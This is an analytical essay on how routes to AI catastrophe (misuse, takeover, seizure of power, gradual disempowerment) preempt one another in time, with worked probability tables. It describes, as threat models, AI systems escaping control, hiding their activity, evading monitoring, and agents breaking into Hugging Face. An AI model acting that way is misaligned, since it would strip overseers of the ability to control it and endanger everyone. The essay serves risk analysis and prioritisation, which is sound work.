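# Timing and Preemption Among Routes to AI Catastrophe

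## Several routes to catastrophe, one of them first

Advanced artificial intelligence might lead through several routes to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. For example, terrorists could use an AI system to design a weapon, or AI systems could slip out of human control. These dangers may arise at different times, and a catastrophe without recovery can happen only once. Anyone choosing which danger to work against therefore needs to know how large each one is and what would follow if that danger were averted.

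Suppose there are just two routes to catastrophe, A and B, where a route is a distinct causal path. Route A becomes possible in 2029 and route B in 2034, and each is certain to cause catastrophe as soon as it becomes possible, unless someone blocks it. If nobody blocks either route, the catastrophe comes in 2029. Blocking only A delays it until 2034. Blocking only B changes nothing, because A still causes the catastrophe in 2029. Preventing the catastrophe requires blocking both routes.

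More generally, if route *i* becomes possible at date *t<sub>i</sub>*, the catastrophe comes at the smallest *t<sub>i</sub>* among the unblocked routes. Blocking the earliest route delays the catastrophe until the date of the second earliest. If a route C became possible in 2030, blocking A would gain one year instead of five, although A would be just as deadly as before. The values of the two blocks also can't simply be added. In the original example, an evaluator who scored each block separately would credit the block on A with five years and the block on B with none, but blocking both saves the whole future. Real routes are not certain to cause a catastrophe, which changes the sums, but the value of blocking one route still depends on the others.

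Few authors have written specifically about the timing of routes to AI catastrophe. The useful material comes from the philosophy of causation and from arguments about AI risk made to answer other questions.

### Preemption in the theory of causation

In philosophy, preemption occurs when one cause produces an outcome that a second cause would otherwise have produced later. David Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, works through the standard case, in which Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, so Billy's rock meets only flying glass. Lewis calls Suzy's throw the preempting cause and Billy's the backup.

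Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, but the bottle would have shattered without it, because Billy's rock would have hit a moment later. Usually "A caused it" and "without A it would not have happened" are true together, and the simplest counterfactual theories of causation define the first in terms of the second. In cases of preemption, the first is true and the second is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), preemption has given Lewis's theory more trouble than any other problem. In the two-route example, too, A caused the catastrophe of 2029, but it would be a mistake to infer that removing A would have saved the world.

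Suzy's throw did change when the bottle broke. Lewis's fix is to ask when an effect happens as well as whether it happens, so that something can count as a cause by making its effect come earlier. He compares the bottle with Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw. Kelly would have died eventually without the hanging, but nobody concludes that the hanging did not kill him, because he would have died a different death. The bottle would have lasted only a fraction of a second longer, while Kelly might have lived for decades. Blocking route A can likewise delay catastrophe briefly or for decades, depending on how closely route B follows.

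Blocking A while B stays open delays catastrophe, and people are unsure how to describe delays. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which December rain makes a forest burn in February instead of January. Bennett thinks common sense treats the rain as a cause of the delay but not of the fire. Lewis suspects that people waver because something that delays an event often prevents an early version of it and thereby lets a later version occur. Someone who blocks only A prevents the catastrophe of 2029 but does not prevent catastrophe altogether. This is *deferral*, which means moving catastrophe to a later date without ensuring that it never happens.

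### The routes, and how they carry risk

Four routes come up most often:

- **Misuse:** a small group uses AI to make and release something like an engineered pandemic.
- **Takeover:** AI systems with goals that conflict with human survival escape control and overpower humanity.
- **Seizure of power:** a few people who command advanced AI use it to take permanent control over everyone else.
- **Slow loss of influence:** people hand over work, decisions and institutions to AI piece by piece until they can no longer steer their own future.

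A route is *live* once the capabilities, actors and gaps in defence it needs to reach catastrophe all exist. The first route to go live may not be the first to finish. In Lewis's example, Suzy's rock may land before Billy's because she throws earlier or because she throws harder, and only the order of landing matters. Slow loss of influence could go live before any other route and still be preempted by a takeover that starts years later and lasts a week. The difference between going live first and finishing first is easy to miss because most discussion of AI catastrophe, according to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), portrays sudden and decisive events.

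A *block* stops one route, temporarily or permanently, and leaves the others in place. A *general delay* slows AI development as a whole, so several routes go live later. In the two-route example, a general delay of three years moves A to 2032 and B to 2037. The catastrophe comes three years later, and the gap between the routes stays at five years. Permanently blocking A would postpone the catastrophe by five years, which is longer than a three-year general delay would but shorter than a six-year one.

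Routes also differ in how their risk builds up. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, while a *step risk* is concentrated in a single transition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses an asteroid strike as its example of a state risk. A strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. State risks therefore give a reason to leave the vulnerable condition soon. With a step risk, whether it is better to hurry or wait depends on what people do with the time.

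The first superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything, is the usual example of a step risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) draws the risk as a spike when such a system appears. Delay could lower the spike by giving researchers more time to align the system, that is, to make its goals compatible with human survival. But state risks would keep accumulating during the delay. The natural ones are tiny, about 1 in 10,000 per century by the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, which McAleese uses, so the case against waiting has to rest on dangers that people create. Misuse looks more like a state risk than a step risk, because once the tools for an engineered pandemic are in circulation, someone has another chance to use them every year.

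### Why a single block may change little

Timing and preemption would matter little if there were only one serious danger and one chance to stop it. Two arguments from 2022, both by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the main reasons to think that if the first danger were averted, another would usually follow.

Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now living above 90%. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several failures is enough to cause ruin. Soares lists conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. Some concern the wider world. There has to be a workable plan for using AGI safely, a leading organisation has to accept it and have time to carry it out, and erratic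 government action must not stop it. Other conditions are technical. For example, researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The rest concern the first organisation to build AGI, which has to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under heavy pressure and keep its methods from leaking.

Soares warns against multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival, because the conditions are correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is in general. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product. If ten conditions each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be about 11% if they were independent and 80% if they were perfectly correlated. The length of the list therefore proves less than it seems to, and the argument depends mostly on Soares's low opinion of human competence, for which his main evidence is the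 American response to Covid-19.

His list also covers only one route, the takeover, and describes many ways of failing to block it. The 90% figure is for misalignment alone, and he leaves out misuse because he is fairly optimistic about it once everything else has gone well. The list still bears on the choice between interventions, because a laboratory that repairs its internal culture gains little if nobody has solved alignment, just as blocking B gains nothing while A stays open. But it does not show that several separate routes would each end in catastrophe.

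In a comment on the post, titotal objected that Soares assumes, without listing it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, answered that human scientific ability is a weak by-product of evolution, and pointed to the game of Go, where about a year separated the first AI victory over a professional from the last human victory over the best program. Go is good evidence that machines can pass human skill quickly, but much weaker evidence about a contest in which one side starts with the factories, the armies and the power stations. The two-route example assumes certainty for simplicity, whereas Soares's argument depends on something close to that certainty as a premise, which is contestable.

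Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, adds the element of time. He argues that even if all the powerful actors refrain together from building AGI, this "just delays this time limit", because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, which lets weaker and weaker actors build it. This is a stronger claim than the one often attributed to him, that if one careful developer holds back, a careless one soon builds the dangerous system. In his view, only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would lift the limit. He also argues that it doesn't help for a careful developer to build a weak, safe system, because that would not stop a rival (his example is Facebook AI Research) from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the careful developer must use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents everyone else from building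 an unaligned AGI. His example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI.

In the example, A and B are now the same route started by different developers, and the gap between them is the time the second developer needs to catch up. Restraining the leader delays catastrophe only by that gap, because the second developer can still take the same route.

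The strength of this argument depends on the size of the gap, which Yudkowsky doesn't measure. His figures, which run from six months to three years, are only illustrations. The gap may also change over time. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises Ord's view that a laboratory one year behind stays about one year behind while progress is steady, but that the first laboratory whose AI begins to improve itself could pull many effective years ahead. A careful leader would then have far longer than six months to act, but so would a leader who wanted to seize power. A wide gap therefore weakens the next-developer argument while making a seizure of power more of a worry. Ord also thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will be much easier to see in the systems that exist by then. Yudkowsky would presumably count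 such an agreement as actors refraining in unison. Whether it achieved more than a delay would depend on whether it also covered chip production, research and smaller developers.

### What could end the sequence

Repeatedly deferring catastrophe ends well only if, at some point, no serious route to it remains. Ord calls this condition *existential security*. *What is existential security* explains that the yearly risk must either keep falling indefinitely or be extremely low and roughly stable, though it need not be zero.

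A constant risk of one in a thousand per year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and a 5% chance of surviving three thousand. If the risk instead starts ten times higher, at 1% per year, but falls by a tenth every year, the total over all future time stays below 10%. The decline has to be fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a small total. Ord splits the path to existential security into two stages, which the EA Forum's *Existential security* describes as reducing the most pressing risks and then virtually eliminating all future ones. Blocking A belongs to the first stage, and is worth doing largely because nobody can reach the second stage if the world ends in 2029.

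In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) ask how humanity might survive AI for a few thousand years, not merely for a decade. Their work therefore helps distinguish developments that would bring security from those that would only put off the next danger. They find four main stories. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In the *alignment* story, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity. In the *oversight* story, some systems have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

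A true technical plateau would permanently prevent both misuse and takeover, but nobody can bring one about by effort. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the barriers sceptics usually name, such as a shortage of training data or the need for a new architecture, are obstacles for the next few decades. A barrier that gives way after twenty years would only delay every route to catastrophe.

A ban has to last as long as the danger does. Cappelen and colleagues want it to be an equilibrium, which no party has sufficient reason to leave, and they doubt that this is easy when every developer can gain by defecting and everyone shares the risk. They see hope in accidents that frighten governments into acting. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and Three Mile Island badly set back nuclear construction in the United States. However, neither precedent has held back a technology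 for anything close to a thousand years.

Cappelen and colleagues also describe an uncomfortable case involving accidents, which they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to halt AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. This is not strictly preemption, since losing a city is not an unrecoverable catastrophe. But it shows that a successful safeguard can fail to reduce a later danger and may even increase it, because the loss of the city might have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, which would cause certain harm and only might lead to a ban.

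The alignment story covers two cases. In the first, humanity survives because AI is indifferent to it; the systems might, for instance, leave for space and never return. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this would not last, because the laboratories would go back to work and try to build systems they could use. Indifferent AI would therefore only postpone the danger, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky gives against weak and safe AI. In the second case, an aligned system stays and prevents anyone from building a dangerous successor, so the protection could last.

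Oversight is least reliable over long periods. Every safeguard depends on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Small risks from many partly independent systems add up over the centuries, and although safety techniques may usually keep pace with new capabilities, they will sometimes lag. This argument treats AI as a state risk, whereas McAleese treats it as a step risk. They disagree about whether one powerful system determines how safe all its successors will be. If it does, the danger is in getting that system wrong. But if powerful systems keep arriving and none of them secures the safety of later ones, even excellent oversight only delays a catastrophe.

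Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent destruction. To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. A 50% chance of failure at each layer gives 6.25%, and a 90% chance gives about 66%. This is more compatible than it seems with Soares's view that a single failure is enough for ruin, because most of his conditions are things that have to go right within the alignment layer. But a layer belongs in the calculation only if it holds for the whole period. One that holds for five years delays the catastrophe without changing its probability, unless something happens in those years to strengthen another layer. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest aiming for longer timelines if every story fails, which would delay the catastrophe but leave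 no layer to prevent it.

### When the good outcome comes first

The event that ends the sequence may be a good one. According to McAleese, total risk stops rising after superintelligence arrives, either because the catastrophe has happened or because an aligned system is preventing all the other catastrophes. In the second case, the aligned superintelligence would preempt the remaining routes, as Suzy's rock preempts Billy's.

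Suppose an aligned superintelligence would arrive in 2032 and close route B before it leads to catastrophe in 2034. If nobody blocks A, the world ends in 2029, before the aligned system arrives. Blocking A gives that system time to close B, so it prevents catastrophe altogether instead of delaying it by five years. But if the only way to stop A is a ban that also delays the aligned system until 2036, B comes first and the ban gains only five years. A general delay would move all three dates together without changing their order.

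Waiting for such a system also has drawbacks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the question from the standpoint of people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. As the comparison suggests, the step that could produce an aligned superintelligence could in practice also produce a takeover, although the example gave the good outcome a separate date, as if it were independent of the bad ones. A system strong enough to block every later route to catastrophe, by a pivotal act or in some gentler way, would also give whoever commanded it the means to seize power.

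## Working out which route comes first

Estimating the order of the routes involves a lot of guesswork, but breaking the estimate into parts helps. Any direct estimate of when AI will cause an engineered pandemic is little more than a hunch. It is easier to judge when a model could guide an untrained person through the laboratory work, who would want to do that work, and what would stop them.

### What each route needs

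The first step is to write down the capability, the actors and the gaps in defence that each route needs before it goes live.

| Route | Capability | Actors | Missing defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI help good enough to get a small group through making a weapon | People who want mass death and have a laboratory | Filters on the model, checks on materials, fast vaccines |
| Takeover | AI that can plan over long periods, hide what it is doing and beat human opposition | AI systems whose goals conflict with human survival | Monitoring and containment that such a system can't evade |
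| Seizure of power | AI that can replace the officials and soldiers whose refusal would stop a coup | A few people who command that AI | Legal checks, shared control of the AI, rivals of similar strength |
| Slow loss of influence | AI that does most work better and more cheaply than people | Firms, voters and governments following ordinary incentives | Institutions that keep people's say when nobody needs their work |

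*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a way to fill in such a table. For each of six risks, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then maps the steps between them to find places to intervene. With biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Someone estimating dates can use the same steps, but has to give actors and defences as much attention as the capability.

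The next step is to estimate a range of dates for each entry. A route's live date is the latest of its three dates. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the capability exists by the end of 2028, an 80% chance that willing actors do, and a 50% chance that the defences have a suitable gap. If these are independent, the chance that the route is live by then is 24%. It could be as high as 50% if the three conditions tend to occur together, and below 24% if a visible new capability prompts people to close the gap. Anyone who estimates only the capability date will therefore tend to date routes too early.

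### When a route starts, becomes irreversible and finishes

Once a route is live, three further dates matter: when events along it begin, when people can no longer reverse them, and when the catastrophe is complete. These dates might be weeks or months apart for an engineered pandemic, but decades apart for a slow loss of influence.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes two kinds of doom, everyone dying and the earlier point when humanity has essentially no way out. He quotes the researcher known as davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and, because robotics is hard, extinction ten to twenty years away. Counted from early 2025, that puts loss of control in 2026 to 2030 and extinction in 2035 to 2045. Mowshowitz found the shorter range plausible and could not rule out that the point of no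 return had already passed.

This last remark shows how hard it is to determine the middle date. He was asking whether any way out remained that humanity was "plausibly willing to take", so the answer depends on politics as much as on technology. He also thinks the change may be partly gradual. A range of several years for the point of no return is normal for a slow route.

The middle date, when a route becomes irreversible, is still the most useful one for ordering the routes. Suppose slow loss of influence starts in 2026, becomes irreversible in 2032 and ends human life in 2045, and a takeover starts and finishes in 2030. The takeover preempts the slow route, which started earlier but was still reversible. If the takeover came in 2035 instead, it would still finish first, but the slow route would already have been irreversible for three years. Blocking the takeover would then give people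 ten more years of life without saving the future. The order of the points of no return is therefore what matters for saving the long-term future, though completion dates still affect how long people live.

### An early ordering by AI power

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) made an early attempt to put AI catastrophes in order. They sorted several dozen scenarios by the AI's power and by whose agency causes the harm. They wrote that power "correlates with time", so a scenario's place on the power scale gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare a defence.

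The scale has three levels. *Narrow AI* is good at particular tasks and doesn't improve itself. Catastrophes at this level include accidents in critical infrastructure, terrorists using AI-assisted biotechnology, and swarms of small killer drones. *Young AI* is somewhat above human level, has begun to improve itself, and may turn against its makers, escape and hide. *Mature AI* has already taken over the Earth, and the danger is what it does next, such as turning everything into paperclips. Turchin and Denkenberger expected the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment an AI or a group of AIs gains global power.

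The dates are outdated. Turchin and Denkenberger took them from a 2017 survey of researchers, which gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061, and they placed the AI that rules the Earth in 2100. But they said that predicting exact timings was beyond their scope, and noted that about a tenth of the researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023.

The order of the stages is also out of date. AI started speeding up AI research while human researchers were still needed, whereas their scheme has self-improvement beginning at around human level. The models whose biological risks now worry developers are general-purpose, not specialised as in the scheme. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident covered in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), although the scheme assigns escape from confinement to the young AI stage.

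The AI power a threat requires is an incomplete proxy for when it will arrive, as one of Turchin and Denkenberger's examples shows. A computer virus with some narrow AI in it becomes more dangerous as more robots, drones and connected machines come into use, and they point out that this threat grows if superintelligence is delayed. The virus needs little AI power, which puts it early on their scale, but it also needs many machines to attack, so it could arrive late.

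### Missing capability or working defence

Two routes may be closed today for different reasons. If a route is closed because AI can't yet do what it requires, it will open by default as models improve, even if no one makes a mistake. But if a defence is keeping it closed, it will open only when that defence fails or models become capable enough to get past it.

The best recent evidence on takeover suggests that the main obstacle is AI models' limited capabilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably catch most of the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Review of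 the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

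The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. But if the review's verdict is right, takeover is a route that opens by default, because each stronger model weakens the main reason for thinking the risk is low. Anthropic also lists the possibility that capabilities might change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its case. In line with this, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" between its first two risk reports, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

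The missing capability may include reliability. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that AI agents can do far more than they can do reliably, and that this gap protects against a sudden takeover for now. He expects people to close the gap mostly by rebuilding human work around AI, which worries him more than a rebellion does. If he is right, unreliability delays a takeover but speeds up the slow loss of human influence.

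The barrier to misusing AI for biological weapons seems to have changed from one kind to the other. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a written test, because a person who can answer questions about cell culture may still fail to keep cells alive.

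However, the result doesn't show that the models were useless. If the trial had two equal groups and 10% of novices succeeded without AI, about 28% would have had to succeed with AI for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A smaller effect could still matter if many people tried. The trial also covered only novices, and a trained biologist would start much closer to being able to build a weapon.

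Later judgements are less reassuring. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had seen concerning results in its trials of biological assistance and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. None of these judgements measures what a novice can do in a lab, so they don't contradict Hong and colleagues, who tested models more than a year older.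 But they suggest that for known weapons, filters and a shortage of capable, willing attackers now hold the route back more than any weakness in the models.

It is hard to date the failure of a defence because it can fail without anyone noticing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters had been off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and revised its earlier assessment downwards. Such a gap opens the route only if someone with unfiltered access wants a weapon, and contractors are a narrower group than the public. Still, until the company found the gap, anyone estimating when this defence might fail would have chosen a future date, even though it had failed months earlier.

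### Dates for the capabilities

For takeover and seizure of power, the date when AI becomes capable enough matters most, and forecasts of it moved sharply in late 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the largest change on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

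Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, and then forecast the superhuman researcher in several ways:

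- A straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027.
- Extrapolating how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks gives late 2027.
- Extrapolating how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.
- The group's own model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later when the runs must also match a lower estimate for May.

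These methods agree to within about a year and a half, but several depend on the same company or on METR's estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is consistent with their results. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reported that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

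The group's recent record is another reason for caution. Early in the year, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change and somewhat more confidence. The jump came less than three months later. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures imply. The range for the capability should therefore be wider than the spread between their methods, probably from early 2027 into the 2030s.

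A superhuman AI researcher is also only one of the conditions in the table. It would bring the capability for takeover close, but takeover would still require the system to have conflicting goals and the defences to have a gap. Lifland and colleagues think both are likely because, they say, companies are not on track to align such a system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more agnostic. She says there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, so it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

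### Whether slow loss of influence is a route of its own

The slow route is the hardest to place in the order because people disagree about whether it is a separate route. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI systems coordinating to seek power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy. Consumer spending, which wages largely fund, makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, workers no longer receive most of the income, and production no longer has to follow what they want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors that don't. Each change also makes the others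 harder to resist, for instance when companies use their new wealth to influence policy.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher form of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks, and growth may hide this. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them.

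Tom Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He accepts that human wages could vanish, but people would still own the capital, so if AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs earn wages, the ease of copying them may push their wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax them. Either way, he argues, wealth would be concentrated among a few people without everyone being disempowered. He also finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power against their will if they had truthful, aligned AI to warn them. They are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them coordinate.

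Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. He guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He does construct a stronger case for disempowerment, in which AI is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. Around twenty AI developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell flattering, addictive systems, and people come to accept AIs spending resources on goals of their own. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that slight misalignment would last, because millions of fast AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime.

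Mowshowitz goes further than Kulveit and colleagues. He divides the problem into two phases. In the first, humanity has to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. If it succeeds, he expects gradual disempowerment next, "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". On this account, the slow loss of influence is already under way, but several faster routes could preempt it. Mowshowitz doesn't think this loss requires AIs to be misaligned, to disobey or to collude. He argues that owners will set them up to act alone because that is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who don't.

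The two sides differ over whether owning an AI means controlling what happens to its earnings. Davidson has the stronger economic argument, because competition rewards an owner for letting an AI work unsupervised but not obviously for letting it keep the money. However, his reply applies only to owners. People who live on wages could still lose their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, and Davidson agrees that this would be a different mechanism from a coup, with a similar result.

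Slow loss of influence should therefore stay on the list of routes, but its outcomes should not be counted twice. Security measures that stop a small group from seizing power would not stop markets from concentrating it without any conspiracy. But if every convincing version of the slow route requires misaligned AI, solving alignment would block both that route and AI takeover, and treating the two as independent would exaggerate the remaining danger.

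They also disagree about the middle date. Davidson thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand and respond, whereas takeovers and coups may become apparent too late. Mowshowitz mentions Benjamin Todd's estimate that the process might take five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. If growth hides the shift in influence, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest it might, people could pass that point before they see much evidence of trouble.

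### Turning the ranges into probabilities

When the routes' date ranges overlap, their order is uncertain, but we can calculate the probability that each comes first. The figures below are invented to show the method. The second column gives the range of dates when each route might reach the point of no return. The third gives the chance that the route would reach that point by the end of 2038 if no other route got there first. This chance is spread evenly over the range.

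| Route | Range for the point of no return | Chance if nothing else comes first | Chance of coming first | Chance of coming first if takeover's range is three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2027–2038 | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Takeover | 2027–2032 | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Seizure of power | 2027–2035 | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Slow loss of influence | 2030–2038 | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| None by the end of 2038 | | | 49% | 49% |

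The calculation uses three-year steps. Slow loss of influence has an 8% chance of becoming irreversible between 2030 and 2032. There is a 15% chance that one of the other routes has already become irreversible by the end of 2029, which reduces the 8% to 6.8%. Another route might also become irreversible slightly earlier within the same three years, which reduces it further to 6.2%. Adding the later steps, 5.5% and 5.2%, gives the 17% in the table.

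Slow loss of influence is the largest danger when each route is considered alone, but takeover is slightly more likely to come first because it could start earlier. Moving takeover's range three years later reverses that order. Three years is only about twice as far as the AI Futures Project moved its coding forecast in a single quarter, so such a small lead doesn't deserve much weight. A reader who finds both versions equally plausible can average the last two columns, which puts both routes at about 17%.

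The calculation also assumes that the routes are independent, which they aren't. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would bring both takeover and seizure of power closer. One remedy is to calculate the table separately for early and late arrival of such a system and weight the results by the probability of each. Delaying every route equally would not change the order, but anything that moved one route relative to the others could, such as a monitoring method that delayed takeover until 2033 or a filter that failed unnoticed.

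## Calculating what blocking one route gains

In the opening example, both routes were certain to cause catastrophe. Suppose instead that route A becomes live in 2029 and causes catastrophe with probability *p*, while route B becomes live in 2034 and causes catastrophe with probability *q*. If the two are independent, the probability that humanity survives both is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Blocking A raises this to 1 − *q*, a gain of *p*(1 − *q*).

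Suppose A has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and B has an independent 20% chance. Out of 100 possible worlds that match those odds exactly, 56 have no catastrophe, 24 have one that only A would cause, 14 have one that only B would cause, and 6 have one that either route would cause without the other. Blocking A prevents catastrophe in 24 worlds and blocking B prevents it in 14, but blocking both prevents it in 44, because that includes the 6 worlds where blocking only one route isn't enough. In those 6, as in every world of the opening example, blocking only A delays the catastrophe from 2029 to 2034.

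The dates don't affect this calculation. If B came before A, 56 worlds would still survive, and blocking each route would save as many worlds as before. If the odds are fixed, anyone who cares only about whether humanity survives can ignore the order of the routes.

The order of the routes still affects how many years people live before a catastrophe. If A comes first, people in 30 worlds lose the years from 2029 to 2034. If B comes first, people in only 20 worlds do, a difference that averages half a year per person. Work against an early route also has to finish sooner. A route's odds may also depend on the date it becomes live, in which case order can change the chance of survival.

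### Odds that fall with the date

The *safety progress rate* is the yearly fall in the chance that a route, once live, ends in catastrophe. Suppose route B would have a 95% chance of ending in catastrophe if it became live in 2029, and this chance falls by a tenth of its value each year. The chance would be 85.5% if B became live in 2030, 77% in 2031 and 56% in 2034.

If A is certain, blocking it raises the chance of survival from zero to 44%, the chance of surviving B in 2034. With no safety progress, B would still have a 95% chance of striking, so blocking A would raise survival to only 5%. With progress of 1% a year, survival would rise to about 10%, and with 5% a year, to about 26%. The value of blocking A therefore depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, which the example assumes.

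The gain also depends on the gap between the routes. If B came one year after A instead of five, blocking A would raise survival to only 14.5%, even with progress of 10% a year.

### Blocking A or postponing B

Now let A strike with 30% chance and keep the 10% rate for B. Without any intervention, survival is 0.70 × 0.439, or 30.7%. Blocking A gives 43.9%. Postponing B by two years, to 2036, lowers its chance of striking to 45.4% and gives 38.2%. The comparison changes with A's odds:

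| Chance that A strikes | Survival with no intervention | Block A | Postpone B by two years | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.5% | 43.9% | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 30% | 30.7% | 43.9% | 38.2% | 54.6% |
| 60% | 17.6% | 43.9% | 21.8% | 54.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 43.9% | 0% | 54.6% |

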